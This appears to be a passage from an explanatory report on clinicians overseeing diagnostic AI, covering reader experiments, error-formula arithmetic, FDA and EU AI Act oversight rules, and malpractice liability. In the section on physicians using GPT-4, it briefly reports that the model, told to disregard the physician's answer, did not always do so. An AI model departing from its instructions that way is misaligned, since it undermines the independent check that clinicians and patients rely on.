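Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This does not fit the rival explanation that they let the AI raise their probabilities but not lower them because they fear being blamed for a missed finding. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, since offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds automation neglect in a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after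 AI recommendations.

Agarwal and colleagues' estimates depend on the demanding assumption that the probabilities a radiologist gave without AI reflect everything the radiologist noticed on the X-ray, which nobody can observe directly. If those probabilities leave something out, the estimated ideal reasoner is wrong. The reference standard is the opinion of five specialists, not a biopsy or a later outcome, although the main results hold under several other ways of constructing it. The study first circulated in 2023 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, without peer review.

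Clinicians can give AI advice too little weight on average (automation neglect) and still follow wrong advice in some cases, as they did in the experiments. Agarwal's weights are averages over all cases, most of which were not designed to mislead. Even a small weight can change a borderline judgment, and any weight is too much when the AI's output adds nothing to what the radiologist has already seen. The display may also matter, since Dratsch's radiologists saw only a category, while Agarwal's saw a probability.

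### Dividing the cases between AI and radiologist

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment, a hospital could stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's probability to calculate whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the AI should read each X-ray. They chose the option with the lowest total cost, counting wrong decisions and about $10 of the radiologist's time. From the radiologists' recommendations, they inferred that a false positive was typically half as bad as a missed finding.

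When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, seeing its output made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was even more accurate. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, and they did better without seeing its output. A radiologist using AI is therefore the best choice in only a few cases.

The best way to divide X-rays between the AI and radiologists depends on the cost of a missed finding. For airspace opacity, if a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should read almost every X-ray because the radiologist's time costs more than it saves. If a missed finding has a very high cost, radiologists should read 51% of the X-rays, most of them without the AI. Compared with having radiologists read every X-ray alone, the most accurate division leads to fewer costly errors and saves about $4.90 per case.

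The result depends on how people behaved in this experiment. If radiologists reasoned ideally, the best policy would send many more X-rays to a radiologist working with the AI. Training radiologists to allow for the overlap might therefore justify joint reading, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test such training.

The policy would also remove the clinician from the loop for about half of the X-rays or more, so nobody would correct the AI's confident mistakes. It leaves radiologists out of those cases because, overall, radiologists with AI were less accurate on them than the AI alone. But the calculation covers one finding at a time. An X-ray that the AI confidently clears of airspace opacity may still show a broken rib, and a radiologist who has to check for fractures will see the lungs as well. Radiologists may also read differently if they know they receive only the cases in which the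 AI had low confidence, a question Agarwal and colleagues leave to later research. The sorting also works only as long as the AI's confidence is justified at the hospital that uses it.

The idea has support among clinicians. Eric Topol, a physician and researcher, and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, wrote an editorial in the journal *Radiology* calling for a clear separation of roles between clinicians and AI. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Rajpurkar described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

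### Which radiologists gain from AI?

In Agarwal's experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with the AI on the two main findings. To reserve joint reading for them, a hospital would need to identify them in advance. Yu and colleagues (2024), a team that included all four of the experiment's authors, used data from 140 of the radiologists to look for traits that predict who improves. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary of the result, neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who improved.

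Chance is one reason prediction is difficult. A radiologist who has a bad run of cases without AI looks weak, then seems to improve when the run ends. Unless researchers allow for this, weak readers will appear to gain more from AI than they do. Yu and colleagues therefore split each radiologist's cases, using some to judge ability and others to calculate improvement.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined the question using all 227 radiologists and 15 findings. Their average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Martin also considered calibration, or how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. The less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI, and among those of similar accuracy, the better calibrated gained more. A radiologist one standard deviation more accurate than average gained 0.69 percentage points less, and one who was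 one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more.

This makes sense, because people can benefit from advice only if they have room to improve and some idea of when they are likely to be wrong. But when accuracy was considered alone, its association narrowly missed statistical significance, and neither association was significant when Martin repeated the analysis on 140 radiologists, probably close to Yu's sample. Martin also co-wrote the earlier experiment on non-clinicians, whose result the main analysis supports. The associations are too small and uncertain for a hospital to use in deciding who should read with AI.

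### Physicians with a language model, and the model alone

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written general medicine cases, some with access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and some with conventional resources only. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' scores. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians with conventional resources.

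One explanation was that the physicians did not know how to prompt the model, since about a third had never used generative AI. Everett's team, which included some of the same researchers, therefore designed a system that depended less on prompting. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse the case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, criticize both and invite discussion. They tested it with 70 American physicians, who had an hour to complete up to six of the written cases Goh's team had used.

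The researchers randomly assigned each session of participants to one of two workflows. In one, 27 physicians entered the case and read the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources, then entered the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers. The second group's first answers served as the comparison without AI.

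| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which matches the AI's median score. Both workflows did significantly better than conventional resources. The differences between the two workflows, and between either workflow and the AI alone, were not statistically significant.

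This result is only limited evidence that physicians with AI do as well as the AI alone. The score for the AI alone comes from 30 answers, five for each case. The trial had enough participants to detect a 10-point difference between the workflows, but it could easily have missed a three-point difference. Physicians with AI may do as well as the AI alone or a few points worse, and the trial provides no evidence that they do better.

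The score also measures more than diagnosis. Only four of the 19 points for each case were for the final diagnosis and the next steps. Most of the others were for listing evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, which a language model can do quickly and at length. On the four points that matter most for the patient, the group who saw the AI second improved in 36% of cases after reading its analysis and got worse in 8%. The number of cases with full marks on those points rose from 61 to 88. Nearly all the physicians said seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence, and they must include some whose answers had got worse.

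On those four points, physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9% better than those who saw it second. This conflicts with the common advice that clinicians should commit to an answer before they look at the AI's. One possible reason is that the AI was less independent when it came second, which would make it less useful for finding the physician's mistakes. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The model was instructed to disregard the physician's answer while making its own analysis, but it did not always do so.

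In other fields, too, most studies of human-AI collaboration did not find that people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone, according to a meta-analysis cited in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024).

### Would human correction make a better AI worse?

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that review by clinicians will soon do harm. Their central claim, as quoted in Medical Economics, is that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together, so keeping humans in the loop to correct the AI's errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

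*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), an Axios article, reports the rest of the argument by Emanuel and his co-authors. They hold that generative AI already equals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to grow because the models keep improving while physicians may lose skill by relying on them. They predict that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some, perhaps much, of this work by 2030.

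Three of the four have a financial interest in the conclusion. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece, points out that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which uses AI to provide primary care and could benefit if regulators stopped requiring a human in the loop. Vinod Khosla backs OpenAI, according to the trade newsletter Fitt Insider. These interests are a good reason to check the argument, but they don't show that it is wrong.

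The error formula shows that the central claim does not follow from averages. On a yes-or-no question, a clinician who overrides the AI either corrects a mistake or creates one. Review therefore reduces errors whenever more than half of the overrides are right. Even a clinician who is less accurate than the AI can meet that condition by overriding it rarely and only for good reasons.

However, the condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves, as the earlier illustration showed. The table gives the highest false override rate at which review breaks even, calculated from the formula and not measured in a study.

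| AI error rate | Clinician catches 20% of errors | Clinician catches 40% | Clinician catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the clinician corrects 40% of its errors, review adds more errors than it removes once the clinician overrides more than about one in 250 of the AI's right answers. Emanuel and his co-authors are therefore right about the direction of the trend. If the AI keeps improving and the clinician's habits stay the same, review will eventually make the results worse, unless the clinician never overrides a right answer.

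Agarwal's experiment tests the claim, because its AI outperformed most of the radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85. The researchers also calculated the best statistical combination of the AI's predictions with those of radiologists who had the clinical history but not the AI, and it scored 0.88, so the radiologists, though mostly weaker, knew something the AI did not. Giving them the uncertain cases would also have led to fewer serious errors than leaving every case to the AI. But when the radiologists tried to combine the two sources themselves, the gain disappeared. Clinicians can therefore improve on a superior AI, but they may not do so in the usual arrangement, where they look at its output and decide.

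*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* suggests a narrower role for the human. Suppose a fixed rule combines the human's and the AI's probabilities into one decision. To be reliable in every situation, the rule must in effect leave the decision to one party, unless more is known about how the two sets of probabilities are related. One workable arrangement is for one party to decide and the other to intervene only where something is obvious. Confidence alone does not justify intervening, because a very confident party can still be less accurate than the other.

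Suppose a physician reviews 10,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong in 100 of them. The physician overrides only plainly absurd outputs, correcting ten errors but making five right answers wrong. This removes a net five errors, and the ten corrected may have been among the most dangerous. But the physician catches only 10% of the AI's errors, a much weaker safeguard than most people imagine when they hear that a doctor checks every result. It is also unclear whether physicians could intervene so rarely, since Goldsmith-Pinkham's radiologists disagreed with the software on 16% of flagged scans and 3% of the others.

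A hospital can find out whether its clinicians' overrides do more good than harm without knowing their catch rate. It needs an independent answer only for the cases in which they overrode the AI, so that it can count how many overrides were right. This count would not show how many AI errors the clinicians had accepted, but it would directly test Emanuel's claim for that tool in that hospital, at least for yes-or-no questions where one kind of mistake is not much worse than the other.

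### What written cases leave out

Much of the evidence that AI outperforms physicians comes from written cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most recent comparisons use simulated or structured cases, which do not establish that a system is safe or effective with real patients. In a written case, someone has already questioned and examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which facts to include. Everett and colleagues make this point about their own trial and add that the format may favour language models, which learn from text that includes similar cases.

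This objection limits what the comparisons prove, but it doesn't favour the clinician in particular. If an AI does worse with real patients than with written cases, a physician who depends on its analysis may too. Newer models are also likely to score higher than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. The objection is strongest when the physician has bedside information that the AI lacks. In Agarwal's experiment, the AI lacked the clinical history, which improved radiologists' estimates when the AI's assistance did not.

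In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues for caution based on medicine's decades of work on quality improvement, a field that traditionally judges care by its structure, processes and patient outcomes. A high score on a written case is at most evidence about a process. Only trials with patients can show whether they live longer or suffer less.

The American Medical Association (AMA) objects that diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work. Its August 2026 framework describes human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology as lasting duties of physicians. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine. He also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

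This is a reasonable answer to the idea that AI will replace doctors, but a poor one to the narrower claim that doctors make diagnoses worse when they correct an AI that is more accurate than they are. A physician could explain the AI's diagnosis, examine the patient and discuss treatment without having the power to change that diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues similarly suggest that radiologists and AI may be substitutes in diagnosing a particular case but complements in the job as a whole. The AMA also has an interest in the outcome because it represents doctors, whose role is in dispute.

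### Who answers for the AI's mistakes?

Someone has to be accountable when a patient is harmed, and at present that is usually the clinician. The clinical reference service epocrates notes that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability rules are designed around a supervising human. Emanuel acknowledges the problem, and in an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) he urged health systems to start working out how to use AI and how to pay for it.

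Robert Wachter, a physician and the author of *A Giant Leap*, a book on AI in health care, worries about how keeping clinicians in the loop affects them. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he recounts a question from Michelle Mello, a Stanford expert on health law: if the AI was right the last 20 times and the physician has learned to trust it, is it fair that the physician is the one who gets sued when it makes a serious mistake?

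An AI that is wrong in one case in 20 still has a 36% chance of being right 20 times in a row, so a physician who sees 20 right answers can easily come to trust it more than its record justifies. Mello's question is a problem for both sides of the dispute. Autonomous AI would leave patients without an obvious person to hold responsible. But keeping a clinician in the loop for accountability protects patients only if being responsible makes the clinician check more carefully; otherwise, it only determines who pays for the harm.

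## Does being responsible for the decision make clinicians check more?

American and European rules leave the final diagnosis to the clinician. They also impose duties meant to ensure that the clinician can check the AI's advice, and most of these duties fall on the software's maker.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that helps to diagnose disease as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some programs that advise health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains the four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiograms. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms and test reports, and it must give professionals recommendations rather than directives. It must also let them independently review the basis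 for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software's advice.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the last condition by stating who the software is for and what data it needs, and by explaining in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should include the patient information relevant to each recommendation and indicate any missing data. In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram report. Its maker discloses its purpose, its intended users and that the algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA still considers the software a device because the clinician can't tell which items in the patient's record it used, whether its results apply to other groups of patients or which variables mattered most.

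The exemption also excludes software, such as a stroke or sepsis alarm, that supports critical, time-sensitive decisions. The FDA reasons that clinicians probably wouldn't have time to review the advice, and that urgency increases automation bias. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

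AI that reads X-rays, mammograms or tissue slides cannot qualify for the exemption because it analyses images, so the FDA regulates it however easily a clinician can check it. The exemption matters more for programs that suggest diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules even if such a program offers a single diagnosis, provided that the alternatives are highly improbable and the program meets the other conditions. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the changes let more products reach the market without FDA review.

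For these products, the clinician's review takes the place of the regulator's. The developer has to supply the information for that review, and the FDA says some developers may need to test usability. The agency does not ask developers to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. The guidance is not binding and creates no duties for hospitals or clinicians.

### What European law requires

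The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight also covers AI that reads images. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The maker must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

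Awareness is a modest goal, since wrong advice misled the physicians in Qazi's trial despite their training. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Article 14 also does nothing about people's greater trust in more accurate systems.

Article 14 places no direct duty on the clinician. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that a separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

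Hospitals now have longer to prepare because the amending regulation, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, came into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes substantially afterwards. The law firm COBALT points out that the regulation does not define "substantially", so some older tools may never come under Article 14.

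Until then, makers of diagnostic AI have to follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which contains little about oversight. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two laws for software that reads prostate scans and found that human oversight duties come almost entirely from the AI Act.

| Rule | Maker | Hospital | Clinician |
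|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, for exempt software | Explains the purpose, data, methods and test results, and the basis of each recommendation | No duty | No duty, but the exemption assumes that the clinician uses independent judgment |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for medical devices | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns competent, trained staff with authority and support, and monitors the system | Carries out the oversight that the hospital assigns |

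A maker can comply with both rules without showing that clinicians notice errors. Clinicians' reasons to look for errors come mostly from professional duty and malpractice law. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, notes that malpractice law traditionally holds clinicians liable.

### Accountability in the cockpit and the laboratory

Psychologists define "accountability" as the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to somebody else. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested its effect on automation bias in a study published in 2000, in which students did a simulated flight task like the one in Skitka's report to NASA. The students they made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Wilkins, whose thesis cites the study as evidence that accountability improves performance, found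 surprisingly little other research on accountability and automation.

The benefit depends on what people have to answer for. Having to justify the accuracy of each decision gives students a reason to compare the aid's advice with the instruments, but having to justify slow responses gives them a reason to accept it. Radiologists may face both pressures at once, because the law holds them responsible for accuracy while their department may judge them by how many scans they read. A backlog is also visible immediately, while a missed cancer may come to light a year later.

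Another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated military task, identifying targets with an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, except when the researchers had made them accountable. This suggests accountability protected them from the worse aid. But an even split would put only 13 students in each of the four groups, so the lack of a difference among accountable students could easily be due to chance.

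Professional pilots are a closer comparison with clinicians, and the results for them are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. But those who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

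The second result is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The first may have occurred because pilots are already responsible for the lives of everyone on board, so an experimenter can add little to their sense of responsibility. Clinicians are more like the pilots than the students because they already answer for their patients, so another reminder on the screen may have little effect.

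The pilots were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that were not there. Clinicians' explanations after the event may be unreliable in the same way. For example, a radiologist may sincerely recall comparing the AI's mark with last year's scan without having done so.

Researchers do not appear to have published an equivalent experiment in which randomly chosen clinicians have to justify the diagnoses they make with AI. In the closest experiment, Agarwal's, some radiologists could earn a bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. But a bonus does not involve explaining a mistake to a patient or a court. The claim that responsibility makes clinicians check AI more carefully therefore rests mainly on studies of students and pilots.

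This gap in the evidence also makes it harder to interpret the catch rates from written cases and reader studies, where participants knew that no patient would suffer and nobody would sue. If responsibility improves checking, clinicians may catch more errors in practice than in these studies, but the difference will be slight if the effect is as small as it was for the pilots.

Accountability can also make decisions worse. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla cite research in which people made poorer decisions because they anticipated what a third party would prefer. A physician who expects a court to trust the AI has a similar reason to agree with it, whether or not it is right.

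### Blame for following the AI and for overriding it

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives an example from thyroid care. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the endocrinologist accepts the output, the patient may undergo unnecessary and potentially harmful care. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the AI is right, the patient suffers from the delay and the endocrinologist may be liable for it.

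A clinician can be at fault for ordering an unnecessary biopsy or for missing a cancer after the AI's warning. The missed cancer is worse for the clinician because it looks like negligence, whereas an unnecessary biopsy usually looks like caution.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can affect a decision. Suppose a missed cancer would be 100 times as bad for the clinician as an unnecessary biopsy, counting lawsuits, reputation and distress. Overriding the flag is then in the clinician's interest only if the chance of cancer is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. Suppose also that, for the patient, the delayed diagnosis would be ten times as bad as the unnecessary biopsy. The patient is then better off without the biopsy if the chance of cancer is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a nodule's chance of being cancer is between about 1% and 9%, a biopsy is in the clinician's interest but not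 the patient's, and the paperwork for an override widens that range.

An endocrinologist in this position might study the nodule carefully, conclude that it is very probably benign and order the biopsy anyway. Responsibility would have made the clinician check more, but the AI's error would be no less likely to reach the patient. Fear of blame for overriding a flag would lower the false override rate in the error formula, which helps, but it would also lower the catch rate for false alarms.

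Many radiologists worry about lawsuits. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of members of the Society of Breast Imaging in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, so a patient's lawyer could later find a mark that the radiologist dismissed. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

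### How mock jurors and physicians assign blame

Some experimental evidence supports the fear of being blamed for overriding a correct AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and his team. More than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions varied in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when it had. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post from a company that sells radiology AI, reports that 72.9% of participants decided against the radiologist in that situation.

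The same team found that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a bleed if the AI had also missed it than if the AI had flagged it, according to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. This gives radiologists a strong reason to take flags seriously but little extra reason to search where the AI has marked nothing, which is where Chen's readers missed many cancers.

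AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates. This is reasonable, because a jury that isn't told the error rates sees only the one flag that was right. If many of a tool's flags are false alarms, a careful radiologist will reject some flags and will occasionally be wrong to do so.

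In a 2026 follow-up study, Bernstein and his colleagues gave nearly 300 mock jurors one of two versions of a malpractice case, which differed in whether the radiologist had reviewed a CT scan once or twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes the case, in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when there had been two reviews. AJMC (2026) cautions that the result may not predict real trials, and that a second reading may not protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

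The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the jurors were giving credit for effort. Malpractice law is supposed to work roughly this way, since liability depends on whether the clinician took reasonable care and not only on whether the diagnosis was right. This gives hospitals a reason to introduce a second reading. But a recorded second reading protects the radiologist even if it finds nothing, so a hospital could reduce its legal risk without catching more errors.

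All these jurors were lay Americans. In Germany, court-appointed medical experts have much more influence over malpractice cases. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, therefore questioned 248 German physicians as well as 1,202 American and 1,358 German laypeople. The case concerned treatment, not diagnosis: a patient with ovarian cancer was harmed after receiving either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and her physician had either accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation about the dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

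| What the physician did | American laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted AI advice to give standard care | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected AI advice to give standard care | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted AI advice to give nonstandard care | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected AI advice to give nonstandard care | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale. All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept advice to give standard care than to reject it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, the ratings for accepting and rejecting its advice were statistically equivalent. The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults. Legal scholars had expected physicians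 to face more liability if they followed an AI's advice to depart from standard care.

Accepting the AI's advice was not significantly worse for the physician than rejecting it in any of the groups. A physician who only wanted to avoid blame would therefore do well to follow the AI. This pressure is moderate, though, since the largest gap between accepting and rejecting was about 0.7 points, and even the least favourable average was above the middle of the scale. The participants also judged a short text alone, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the evidence.

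Together, the liability studies suggest that the law encourages clinicians to agree with the AI and to be able to prove that they looked. This would improve checking only where protecting themselves legally also means checking more carefully, for example when a radiologist takes a second look and finds the bleed that the AI had flagged. None of the studies measured how clinicians behave when they face this risk, so the effect on their catch rate is unknown.

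### Who should bear the risk?

Toro-Tobon and his colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. Clinicians who are already short of time become ultimately responsible for systems whose workings they cannot see. Hardly anyone else checks some of these tools. Hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, and general practitioners may use general-purpose language models. Both kinds of tool are often unregulated.

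Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, sees this as a failure to divide the work. Regulators or national laboratories can test whether a tool works at all, and hospitals can test whether it works on their own patients. But much of the work still falls to the individual clinician, and Price cites a growing body of research showing that clinicians are poorly prepared for it. In his view, the idea that final responsibility belongs to the physician doesn't fit well with how medicine and its technology now work.

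The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a similar pattern in other automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. The term only partly fits the endocrinologist, who could have overridden the AI. It better fits a clinician who has no time to review the output or no authority to reject it.

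If clinicians are held responsible for the AI's mistakes, developers also have less reason to prevent them. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* observed in 2020 that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers of medical AI liable. A reputation for errors would still hurt a developer's sales, but only if hospitals could tell the AI's errors from their own clinicians'.

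The best argument for keeping the clinician responsible is that patients need someone to explain the diagnosis, reconsider it when the symptoms do not fit and arrange treatment if it was wrong. Price acknowledges that the clinician in the room presumably knows the patient and the local health system, which a distant software company does not. It is also easier to claim compensation when a named clinician is responsible. To sue the maker, a patient may have to show how the software caused the error, which is difficult because many AI systems are opaque. Relieving clinicians of liability without making anyone else liable would leave patients worse off, and could weaken whatever motive clinicians now have to check.

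But a clinician can answer to the patient without bearing all the liability for the AI's errors. One sensible way to divide it, based on the error formula, would be for each party to answer for the rates it can change. The maker has the most control over *e*, the AI's error rate, and the clinician has some control over *c* and *o*, the rates of catching errors and wrongly overriding correct outputs. However, *c* and *o* also depend on the hospital, which decides how many cases clinicians must review in an hour and what happens to those who disagree with the software.

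## When does oversight become a formality?

Oversight is nominal, and gives little protection, when a clinician signs off every AI output but the review has little chance of changing a wrong one. In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set four conditions for avoiding this. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI*, gives the conditions more formal names, calling the last one "intervention effectiveness". That is a stricter test, because a clinician may be able to intervene and still not change what happens to the patient.

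The conditions come from reasoning about what a reviewer needs, and experiments suggest that meeting them is not enough. The physicians in Qazi's study had time, training and complete freedom to ignore the advice, but they seem to have missed about four in ten of the planted errors. A clinic that doesn't meet the conditions will probably do worse.

### Knowing where the tool fails

To catch errors, a clinician needs to know which patients the developers tested the tool on and where it tends to go wrong, but the public record is thin. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, cite a review of 1,012 FDA-published summaries of AI devices, in which the average transparency score was 3.3 out of 17. Another review found clinical performance studies reported for 505 of 903 devices. Only 41 of those studies followed patients forward in time, and only 12 were randomized.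 Liu and Liu caution that these figures cover only public information, so other studies may exist.

The two reviews measured what makers disclose, but did not test whether clinicians who know more about a tool catch more of its errors. In *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, van Voorst concludes from discussions with 121 clinicians and 35 ethicists and engineers that oversight gets worse when clinicians lack digital literacy. These discussions are evidence about how professionals experience the work, but they did not measure the share of errors clinicians catch.

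Individual clinicians cannot get some of the knowledge they need to oversee a diagnostic AI. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that an endoscopist cannot inspect the training data, modify updates or independently detect when patients no longer resemble those the system was trained on.

An invented example shows how hard that would be. Suppose a clinician reviews 40 outputs a day, 1% of which are wrong, and catches half of the errors. The clinician then encounters an error every two and a half working days and notices about four in four weeks. If an update doubles the error rate, the clinician will notice about eight. But chance alone would produce eight or more in about one four-week period in 20, so a single clinician could easily dismiss the increase as bad luck. A hospital that pooled the records of 20 such clinicians would see about 160 corrections instead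 of 80, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. The hospital therefore has to detect this kind of failure and tell its clinicians about it.

### Finding the time

If each check takes three minutes, the clinician in the example spends two hours a day on review. In a five-day week, that is ten hours for 200 outputs, two of which are wrong. With a catch rate of 50%, the hospital has to find and pay for ten hours of a clinician's time for each error caught. That may be good value for catching a missed cancer but poor value for catching a misplaced label.

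The figure of three minutes per check is an assumption. In Yan Chen's study, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram that the AI had not marked, while checking a long written summary against a patient's record could take much longer than three minutes. If a department doesn't schedule time for checking, the clinician has to take time from other patients or spend less time checking. If the clinician spends 30 seconds on each of the 40 checks, they take 20 minutes in total, and the log still records 40 reviews.

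AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, notes that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce the burden on clinicians, but clinicians may check its output less carefully to get that benefit. A business case that counts the time an AI tool saves on reading, but not the time needed to check its output, in effect assumes that the review will be nominal.

The agency's brief also links heavy workload and time pressure to automation bias, but it gives no figures for clinicians. Rosbach's study gives some for pathologists, who made larger errors and gave the AI more weight when they had only ten seconds per image, but it did not test a realistic workload. To measure the effect in a clinic, researchers would have to compare how often clinicians catch the AI's errors on quiet and busy days.

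### Authority on paper and in practice

A clinician usually has the formal authority to reject an AI output, but rejecting it can be harder than accepting it. In Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, the endocrinologist has to document and justify an override but not an acceptance. Fear of liability can also push clinicians toward acceptance.

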